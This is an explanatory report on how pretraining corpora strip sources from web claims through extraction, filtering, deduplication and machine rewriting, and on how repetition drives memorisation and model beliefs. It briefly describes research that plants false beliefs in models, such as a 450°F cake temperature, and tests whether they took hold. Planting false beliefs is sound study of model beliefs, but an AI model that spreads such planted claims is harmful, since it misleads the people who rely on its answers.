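# How pretraining on unsourced, expert-sounding web text shapes what language models believe

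## What pretraining is and what it means for a model to believe something

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When a user types "The Eiffel Tower stands in", the program computes a probability for every word that might come next, and a good model gives "Paris" nearly all of the probability. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to hold a conversation. Most of what they can say about history, medicine or cooking comes from the first stage of their training, called pretraining, in which the program processes trillions of words, many of them from web pages. Some of those pages repeat a claim without giving its source, or rely on a title or affiliation that nobody has checked, and these pages could also shape the model's answers.

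### From web pages to weights

The corpus is the collection of documents that developers assemble for training. A tokenizer, a small separate program, cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a chain of layers. In each layer, later positions in the sequence draw information from earlier ones, and the model predicts the next token from the last position after the last layer.

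*K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually full account of six models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a sense of the scale of pretraining. The largest model has about 379 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. The team also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text by machine, so a "web" corpus may now include a good deal of text that no person wrote.

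Training repeats one step. The model reads the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token; the training program looks up the token that actually comes next and nudges the weights so that this token would get a higher probability another time. The quantity that the program tries to make small is the next-token loss:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1})

Here x_1, x_2 and so on are the tokens of a document, p is the probability the model assigned to x_t given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all positions. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. Developers average the loss over the whole corpus.

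The formula has no term for truth or source, so a false sentence counts in the same way as an accurate one, and the name of the website or author matters only if it appears among the tokens. Suppose ten pages contain the words "The right oven temperature for a cake is", and seven continue with 350°F and three with 450°F. For a model with no other information, the loss is −7 log p − 3 log(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to 350°F. This is lowest at p = 0.7, the share of pages that say 350°F. If seven pages said 450°F instead, the model would give that wrong answer a probability of 0.7. Real models have more context than this and generalise across it, but they still tend to favour claims that appear more often. *PretrainRL* (2026) traces many factual errors to the corpus mentioning some facts far more often than others.

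Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model fitted well to its corpus will produce some errors even if the corpus contains none. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's post on the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), adds that pretraining text has no true/false labels, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. An invented birthday therefore needs a different explanation from a false health claim that hundreds of pages repeat.

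It would be too quick to conclude that a model trained this way cannot track truth at all. Herrmann and Levinstein object that this confuses the goal of a system with the means by which it reaches the goal: evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still track the truth some of the time because doing so is useful. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer a concrete mechanism. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, then a model that registers one falsehood can better predict what follows. They built a toy corpus of sequences with four tokens (a subject, its attribute, a second subject, its attribute). In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. When there are very many possible attributes, the loss that a model saves on the second attribute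 by keeping track of truth is

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is largest when half the sequences are false. Small models trained on such data first memorised the pairs and later developed an internal separation between true and false sequences.

The evidence from real text is more limited. In a corpus of labelled news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels mark whether an event took place, which is not quite the same as whether the writer was wrong. In the toy corpus, the "true" attribute is the one that most often accompanies the subject in the training data. If most pages shared an error, this mechanism would therefore classify the error as true.

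### The stages of training

Finetuning means further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference training often follows, which teaches the model to favour the better of two candidate answers. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the outcome of a task and training strengthens behaviour that scored well. Recent projects add a mid-training stage between pretraining and post-training, with the same next-token loss as pretraining but more selective data. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens.

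Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training therefore used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. The K2 Team attributes most of a model's knowledge to pretraining. A stronger and influential view is that post-training mainly teaches format and style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested a version of this view on six base models (models straight from pretraining) and their post-trained counterparts, and found that post-training mostly changed how a model turned internal information into an answer. The change could be large, and it improved some judgements and worsened others. A model may well learn a claim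 from web text, then, but post-training affects whether the claim appears in its answers.

### What the weights hold and what the prompt supplies

Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can recall from its weights alone. Contextual knowledge is information the model receives in the prompt, such as a document pasted in by a user or the results of a web search run by the system. An answer can draw on both, and readers often cannot tell which information came from which source. Augenstein (2026) notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining.

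A model that is better than another at answering from memory can be worse at answering with a search tool. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested late-2025 models on one set of questions from memory, all with answers in Wikipedia, and on another set with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 from memory (63.2% to 55.8%) but lower with search (63.9% to 77.7%).

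*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tests how models answer when the prompt contradicts what they memorised in pretraining. The prompts contain a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Across 31 models, larger ones tended to favour the memorised answer, and so did most models when the country was one that texts mention often. But in one model, Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. The answer to a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model learned in pretraining.

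### When a model counts as believing a claim

Researchers have defined belief in language models in several ways. Under the simplest definition, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a model believes a claim if it consistently gives that claim, or an equivalent one, when asked directly. This is easy to measure but too weak for this report, because a model can meet the definition and still change its answer when given misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that one model answered correctly thirty times out of thirty. When they added misleading context to the prompts, such as several other agents agreeing on a wrong name, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

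A model may also repeat a sentence as a string simply because it appeared often enough in the training data, much as a person can recite a line in a language they do not speak. If the model outputs "bake at 450°F" whenever the prompt contains "cake", that shows a strong association between two bits of text, but not yet that the model would set an oven to 450°F.

The rest of this report uses a stricter, three-part definition of belief from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had planted false claims in a model and needed a way to judge whether it really believed them. Their running example is the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

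**Does the claim carry over to related tasks?** A researcher can ask the model to write the control program for a smart oven, without telling it the right temperature, and see which number it puts in the code. A less direct test is to ask for a bakery's yearly maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

**Does it survive challenge?** A belief in this sense persists when the model is told that its training included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or when a second model argues against 450°F for several turns. This test measures how firmly the model holds a claim, not whether the claim is right. Giving way is often better because, as Fouilhé and colleagues point out, facts change, and a model should usually accept a newer fact from the prompt.

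**Does the model represent the claim internally the way it represents true statements?** Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They train the probe on statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to the cake claim. The claim passes if the probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

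The last of these tests needs the most care. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From the fourth layer on, the probes classified plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10 they labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true, which suggests that they had picked up the form of the sentence rather than its truth. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Probes remained less reliable on statements that require counting or arithmetic, so a result about a simple fact deserves more trust than one about a chain of reasoning.

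A model's answers can also disagree with its internal states, so measuring only one can give an incomplete picture. For statements containing a negation, Laubrock's probes distinguished true from false with scores at or near the maximum in every model, but several base models still answered badly until post-training corrected the problem.

Some philosophers will want more than three tests. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that not every internal representation is a belief, because beliefs are held to a standard of truth and a false belief is therefore defective. Herrmann and Levinstein treat belief as a matter of degree. The better a representation meets their standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like. The word can be useful without settling what a mind is. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder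 (2026) gave each model sixteen differently worded questions and decisions about the same case, such as whether a patient should have a kidney test. They inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much poorer for weaker ones. The prompt described the cases, so the result supports the general notion of model belief more than any claim about facts learned from the web.

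### Style, credential, citation and record

People who worry about "authoritative" web text may have any of four things in mind. The table illustrates each with the claim that cold barley tea shortens a migraine. The claim, the trial and the journal are all invented.

| | The claim as a page might print it | What it would take to check |
|---|---|---|
| Expert style | "Oral intake of 250 ml of chilled barley infusion at onset reduces mean migraine duration." | The wording offers no lead |
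| Asserted credential | "As a neurologist of twenty years' standing, I can tell you that cold barley tea shortens a migraine." | Proof, from outside the page, of who the writer is |
| Citation | "Cold barley tea shortens a migraine, as Hallam's 2019 trial in the *Northern Headache Review* found." | The trial itself: whether it exists, and whether it found this |
| Record of being right | "Cold barley tea shortens a migraine," on a site where 94 of 100 earlier health claims held up | A tally of the site's earlier claims against later evidence |

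Expert style consists of vocabulary and tone, which anyone can imitate, including a language model. An asserted credential may be true, but the page gives the reader no way to check it. A citation is better in one respect, because it names something the reader can look up. But the model doesn't look up citations during pretraining. It is trained to predict the tokens in "Hallam's 2019 trial" whether or not there was a trial.

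The record differs from the other three because it is a fact about the source rather than the sentence. A website with a long history of accuracy and a website with no such history can print the barley claim in identical words. Next-token training can pick up style, credentials and citations directly because they are text on the page. It could pick up a record only indirectly, if the corpus identifies the site and also contains enough other evidence of how often the site has been right.

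Experiments do not always distinguish a source's asserted credentials from its track record. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested how models respond to misleading text from sources of different credibility. They ranked media and friends as low, blogs as medium, and academic papers or famous news outlets as high. The prompt stated the kind of source, which is closer to an asserted credential than to a track record. A model that defers to an "academic paper" in such a test is responding to the label, and might also defer to a journal that has retracted many of its papers.

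## How claims lose their sources before training begins

A model could learn which websites tend to be right only if its training text showed where each claim came from, but the text usually doesn't. Some of this information is lost when people repeat claims online without citing a source, and developers remove much of the rest when they turn web pages into a corpus.

### Copying on the web

In a well-known example from 1981, the haematologist Terence Hamblin wrote in the *British Medical Journal* that spinach owed its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point, which had led early researchers to overstate its iron content tenfold. He gave no source. Later academic writers repeated the story, citing Hamblin or one another, so readers could find it with a respectable reference that led back to an unsourced article. When the criminologist Mike Sutton looked for the original error in 2010,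 he found no evidence of it. Ole Bjørn Rekdal retells the case in *Academic urban legends* (2014).

The number of pages that repeat a claim is therefore a poor measure of the evidence for it. Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1:9, a probability of 10%, and that a report of the claim is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 3, so after k independent reports

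odds = (1:9) × 3^k.

Suppose a claim starts with 1:9 odds of being true, and each independent report triples those odds. Five independent reports bring them to 27:1, or about 96%. If one writer made the report and four others copied it without checking, the odds are only 1:3, or 25%. With two independent reports and three copies, they are even. Real cases can fall between these, because some writers check a claim before repeating it. The calculation requires knowing which pages depend on which, but five pages in a corpus look much the same in all three cases.

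### One page through the pipeline

In an invented example, a health website claims that cold barley tea shortens a migraine. The page has a neurologist's byline, a publication date and a link to a 2019 trial. A year later, the editors add a notice at the foot of the page saying that the trial found no effect. Two openly documented pipelines show what could happen to this page. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the company Hugging Face. The Allen Institute for AI describes a newer pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025).

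Both start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Its main files hold the full HTML of each page, so the address, byline, date and link are still there. The correction is there too if the crawler visited after the editors added it. Earlier snapshots hold the page without it, and FineWeb combines 96 snapshots.

A crawl also misses publishers who block it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for state-run and state-funded news outlets. Among the English-language pages they found, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Those figures classify outlets by their 2025 labels in every year; with 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. They attribute the final, steepest part of the rise to independent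 outlets opting out of crawling. State media made up about 0.2% of English pages in 2025, but the finding suggests that a corpus can lose some of its more independent sources before any filter runs.

Developers next convert the HTML into text, which removes most links. Penedo and colleagues used trafilatura, an open-source tool meant to keep the main text and drop menus and other clutter. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), their code left the tool in its default plain-text mode. That mode would keep the words "a 2019 trial" on the barley page but drop the link behind them. The byline, date and correction notice stay only if the tool treats them as part of the main text. C4, an older corpus, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, which would remove most bylines. The developers of Llama 3 removed Markdown, the symbols that mark headings and links in plain text,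 because they found it made their model worse.

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* attributes the flat text of the older corpora to default settings and convenience, and it also describes a converter that keeps links with their addresses. The loss is therefore avoidable, but newer pipelines don't always avoid it. The Allen Institute removed web addresses from the academic PDFs in its corpus and markup from its copy of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors write footnotes as markup, so the articles probably lost their footnotes too. The choice of tool can also affect whether a page is included at all. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran three extraction tools on the same crawl files, and different pages passed the later filters depending on the tool.

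The next filters are simple rules. The Allen Institute checked web addresses against a blocklist of spam and adult sites, removed pages that were very short, very long or repetitive, and kept only English text. These steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. One FineWeb rule removes a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. None of these rules depends on whether a page gives sources, and a page made up mostly of short references could fail some of them.

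Deduplication follows. Penedo and colleagues divided each page into overlapping runs of five words and used a method called MinHash to estimate what share of these runs two pages have in common. If that share is s, the chance that the method matches the pages is

1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

This comes to 77% when s is 0.75 and 98.8% when s is 0.85. They kept one page at random from each group of matching pages, while the Allen Institute kept the one with the latest crawl date. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes another recent model, also reports keeping only one from each group.

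If the corrected and uncorrected versions of the barley page fall into one group, choosing at random may keep the uncorrected one. Keeping the copy with the latest date favours the corrected version, unless the crawler found an uncorrected copy on a blog a month later. In either case, the corpus records the address of the copy that was kept, which may not be where the claim first appeared.

Deduplication helps with copied evidence because it can reduce five word-for-word copies to one, but it removes far fewer paraphrases. By the formula above, two pages that share half of their five-word runs have only about a 5% chance of matching. FineWeb also deduplicates each snapshot separately, because deduplicating across all of them gave worse models, so one article can appear in many snapshots. Li and colleagues counted 118 million state-media articles in the two corpora, but only 58 million after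 removing duplicates across the whole collection. The Allen Institute did remove exact copies across all its snapshots, which eliminated 67% of the remaining pages.

Developers then decide how much of each kind of text to use. The Allen Institute sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of "quality", and trained many small models on different mixtures to predict which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks. It also repeated pages with high quality scores more often. Neither step used a site's record of accuracy. In the final mixture, web pages supplied 76% of the tokens, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

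The last step is packing. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a typical method, which is to put the documents in random order and join them into one long stream, with a special token after each. The training program then cuts the stream into sequences of fixed length, 8,192 tokens for Olmo 3. If a cut falls in the middle of the barley page, the second part begins without the title or byline, and the correction may land in a different sequence from the claim. Probably a minority of pages are split, since the average document in DCLM, another widely used web corpus, is 1,243 tokens long.

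### What the corpus records and what the model sees

FineWeb keeps a partial record of where its text came from. For each page, it lists the web address, crawl snapshot and crawl date, but it has no field for the author, publication date or links. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing pipelines do not retain publication dates. Its own pipeline extracts them to help identify text that may go out of date.

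The training program normally reads only the text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) call this the conventional approach in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, though they and others have experimented with restoring the web address. The barley page would end up roughly as follows.

| | In the crawl file | In FineWeb | What the model normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Yes | Yes, in its own field | Nothing, unless the page prints its own address |
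| Author | Yes, in the byline | No field; in the text if extraction kept the byline | The byline, if it is in the text |
| Publication date | Yes | No field; the listed date is that of the crawl | The date, if it is in the text |
| Link to the trial | Yes | No | The linked words, without the address |
| Footnotes | Yes, if the page has any | In the text if extraction kept them | Whatever is in the text |
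| Correction notice | Only in crawls made after the correction | In the text if extraction kept it | The notice, possibly apart from the claim |

A researcher with the corpus can sometimes identify a source that the model had no way of learning. Li and colleagues could identify state media because FineWeb keeps web addresses. A model trained on the text of the same articles would have to recognise the outlet from its name in the text or its writing style.

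### What quality filters measure

Many pipelines also use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page so that developers can discard low-scoring pages or use high-scoring ones more. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the full DCLM pipeline keeps only 2.1% of the Common Crawl text it starts from. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" narrowly, as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark scores.

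One way to build such a classifier is to train it to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web text. For Olmo 3, the good examples included answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, along with several collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. A page then scores well if it resembles a helpful explanation. The explanation's correctness affects the score only to the extent that correct and incorrect explanations are worded differently.

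The other common method uses a large language model as a grader. To build FineWeb-Edu, a selection of 1.3 trillion tokens from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and kept the pages it scored 3 or more. Under the grading instructions, pages earn points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and a clear writing style, but not for accuracy or citing sources. The team did not want the grader to favour highly technical pages, so the instructions also steer it towards school-level material. As a result, the filter favours textbook prose over academic prose. The selection improved test results. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, against 33% for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb.

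Style alone can change a page's score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two other classifiers rose more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to passing a threshold of 3. Part of the problem is the language model used as a grader, which scored pages an average of 0.77 points higher than human raters did on the 100 pages chosen because rewriting had changed their scores the most.

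Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment suggests that a false page could improve its chances of entering the corpus by adopting an encyclopedic style. It does not show that these filters prefer false pages, because the researchers did not check whether any of the pages were true, and a clearer page may deserve a higher educational score.

How much this matters depends on how much of the text is false. Mohri and colleagues made a brief check of Common Crawl, using keywords to find pages related to exam questions and asking a language model whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In medical genetics they found an average of 2.80 supporting pages per question and 0.23 refuting ones, about twelve to one, and the ratio was higher in the other three subjects. This is reassuring about textbook facts, but it is weak evidence about folk remedies or financial tips, which few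 textbooks cover. The researchers also found that large models trained for long enough did better on unfiltered text than on any filtered version they tried. However, they measured how well the models predicted other text, and they still expect a model to learn a falsehood that its corpus repeats often enough.

Gan and colleagues include factual accuracy in their scoring instructions. They judge that FineWeb and Nemotron-CC, a corpus from the chipmaker Nvidia, partly capture it, and that C4 and DCLM do not address it. But their graders are also language models. They can catch an error that contradicts what they learned in training, but may well miss one that they learned themselves.

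The most direct evidence on whether filters favour pages by people with impressive credentials comes from *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024). *AboutMe* collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and used these pages to identify each site's topic, its location and, for individuals, the occupations they claimed. It then applied ten filters from well-known language models, six for quality and four for language detection, to another page from the same site. For most filters, it tested the effect of keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of pages or removing the lowest-scoring 10%. If occupation made no difference, a filter would keep or remove about 10% of each occupation's pages.

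The actual rates varied widely. One classifier, modelled on GPT-3's, favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. It put 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites in the top tenth, and 33% of those from home inspectors' sites in the bottom tenth. Topic explained much of this variation. A classifier trained on links from Reddit, for example, gave high scores to software and game developers' pages. Pages connected with more prestigious occupations scored higher, but the relationship was weak. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', the reverse of what the researchers had expected. A set of simple rules from the model Gopher, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

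The filters scored a different page from the one with the self-description, so this was not a test of whether claiming a credential raises a page's score. The result suggests that profession affects scores indirectly, because people in certain professions write about subjects, and in a style, that the classifier learned to score highly. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter alone, whereas developers usually combine several. *Data Caricatures* (2025) extended the approach to another group of writers by testing 16 filters on African American Language, which C4's list of banned words was already known to remove disproportionately.

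### Rewriting by machine

Until recently, a page that got through all of this entered training more or less in its author's words. Many developers now also have a language model rewrite web pages and train on the results. *BeyondWeb* (2025) traces the practice to a method published in 2024 and cites several developers that have since built large corpora this way. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. A public dataset of rewritten pages, described in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), has 486 billion tokens.

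The instructions typically specify a change of style or format. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), one prompt specifies clear, well-structured English like that of Wikipedia, and another specifies questions and answers. A rewriter following them could turn "In my experience, and according to one small trial, barley tea seems to help" into "Barley tea shortens migraines", losing the byline, the doubt and the mention of a trial. In these accounts, rewritten text is judged by how well models trained on it perform, and how often attributions survive is still an open question. There is some reason to expect losses, since rewriting can shorten a text considerably. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, the rewritten documents averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals.

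Rewriting also removes differences in style. Spelling mistakes and sales talk give a model some hint about the kind of source a page came from, and that hint disappears if every rewritten page sounds like an encyclopedia.

It can also multiply reports. The megadocs experiments generate several versions of each page and train on them alongside the original. If a developer makes four new versions of the barley page, the corpus has five differently worded documents that make the same claim. MinHash would probably treat them as separate documents, because they share few runs of five words. But together they provide only as much evidence as one report, so the odds that the claim is true are still 1:3.

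## What repeated copies do to memorisation and recall

Five copies of a page provide no more evidence than one, but training adjusts the model's weights again for each copy. Identical copies mostly make a model better at reproducing the text, while rewordings of a claim seem to do more to help it answer questions about the claim. Deduplication removes most identical copies but leaves most reworded ones.

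### How developers find duplicates

C4, the older web corpus, has about 360 million pages, or some 65 quadrillion pairs of pages, which is too many to compare one by one. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) describe two shortcuts that developers still use.

One program finds exact repeats. It joins the whole corpus into a single sequence and builds a suffix array, which lists every position in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the same passage occurs on two pages, its starting positions are next to each other in the list, so a single pass finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues looked for repeats of at least 50 tokens and cut the passage from one of the two pages, leaving the rest of that page in the corpus.

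The other shortcut is MinHash, which the FineWeb pipeline also uses. It estimates the Jaccard similarity of two pages, meaning the number of five-word runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentence "Cold barley tea taken at the first sign of a migraine shortens the attack by several hours" has 17 words and therefore 13 overlapping runs of five words. Changing "migraine" to "headache" alters five of those runs. The two versions share 8 of 18 distinct runs, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 0.44. Each change lowers J less in a longer text. A 500-word page has 496 runs, and ten well-spaced word changes leave J at 446/546, or 0.82. Thirty such changes lower it to 346/646, or 0.54.

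MinHash avoids counting the runs for every pair. A hash function assigns each run an arbitrary number, and the chance that two pages have the same lowest-numbered run equals J. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 such values per page, in 450 groups of 20, and flagged a pair if all the values in at least one group matched. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − J^20)^450,

which is over 99.9% for the page with ten changes and about 0.2% for the page with thirty. A slower check then counts the edits between flagged pages and treats them as duplicates if they are more than 80% alike. The page with thirty changed words would pass easily, at about 94%, but the program would almost never get as far as checking it.

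Lee and colleagues ran both methods on four corpora.

| Corpus | Documents that are near-duplicates | Tokens in a repeated passage of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (news sites) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word (single sentences of news) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% |

These figures understate how repetitive the raw web is, because the developers of C4 and RealNews had already removed simpler kinds of duplicates. Even so, one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times in C4, and one group of near-duplicates contained 250,933 pages. Much of the repeated text in C4 came from templates, such as flight adverts that differ only in the cities and dates. In the news corpora, the repeated text was often the same article published on several sites.

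### Early measurements

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, then had each generate 100,000 samples without a prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.9% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original C4 were part of a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the corpus, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the models trained on the deduplicated versions. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text overall.

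Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out to measure how memorisation grows. They took passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus, gave the opening of each to models trained on it, and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The models belonged to the GPT-Neo family and had between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. The share of passages memorised rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of copies n:

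share ≈ a + b log n

On such a line, going from 10 copies to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Model size and prompt length followed the same pattern. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points, and the largest model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. A test with short prompts can therefore miss much of what a model has memorised.

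A model might also complete a passage because the passage is easy to guess. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the effect was memorisation. The researchers had deliberately chosen a sample with far more duplicated text than the corpus as a whole. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

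The straight line did not hold for the T5 models, which learn by filling in missing words. They were more likely to memorise passages with about 140 copies than passages with 160 to 196, apparently because many of those with about 140 were mostly blank space. T5 also memorised only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size memorised 53.6%. The shape of the curve also depends on what is measured. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites work in which the amount of duplicated text that models generated rose more than proportionally with the number of copies.

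### Controlled repetition

In an existing corpus, the most duplicated passages also tend to be the most formulaic, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing which texts to insert into a corpus and how often. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions up to 256 times each, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

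On nearly all the tests, a given number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so the effect depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model also needed fewer copies than the smaller one. When it trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the passage measurably more probable, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16. Neither number applies directly to a commercial model. FineWeb is thirty times the size of the larger Hubble corpus, which should weaken the effect of 16 copies, while the greater size of commercial models should strengthen it.

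Timing also affected memorisation. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them evenly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Pythia, a family of openly documented models, a lot of memorisation happens early in training. The two results are compatible if further copies of the passages Pythia memorised early appeared later and reinforced the memorisation. The same would probably happen with a claim that circulates for years, because it appears in many crawl snapshots and shuffling the corpus spreads those copies across training.

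von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, tested finer steps, from 1 to 128 exposures, with excerpts from old books in a corpus of about 103 billion tokens. Their 3-billion-parameter model counted as having memorised a 32-token passage if it gave the passage a probability of at least 0.1% after reading the 100 tokens before it. Under ordinary training, each further copy added less than the one before, in line with the logarithmic curve of 2022. Overall the model passed the test on only about 1% of the passages, partly because most of them came from the middle of an excerpt, and models memorise openings better.

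They also trained a second model on rearranged text to teach it to fill in the middle of a passage from the words on both sides. Each copy of an excerpt had its gap in a different place. This model memorised fewer passages in total, but its memorisation rose more steadily with repetition, and at 128 exposures it slightly overtook the first. It was also better at recovering short or partly matching stretches of text, though worse at long exact ones. Showing the same words in varied arrangements seems to produce a looser memory than showing them in a fixed order.

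### Altered copies

Most copies on the web contain small changes, and these altered copies also contribute to memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorisation of the original passage. They generated 100-token passages and tossed a coin to decide whether each one, along with several altered copies, went into the training data. After training a model further on this data, they used the probabilities it assigned to the passages to guess which ones had been included. More accurate guesses indicated stronger memorisation of the originals.

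They then repeated the experiment with exact copies to find how many would give the same accuracy. If ten altered copies give the same accuracy as six exact ones, each altered copy is worth ρ = 0.6 of an exact copy. The results for GPT-Neo 1.3B were as follows.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Worth of one altered copy (ρ) |
|---|---|
| A random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
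| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Three other models of similar size gave comparable values for replaced tokens. Meaning mattered surprisingly little. A copy with 15 random words in it, which may barely make sense, strengthened the memory of the original more than any of the fluent paraphrases did. The paraphrases that strengthened it most also kept the most four-token runs from the original. Shilov and colleagues note that larger models, or models trained from scratch, could behave differently.

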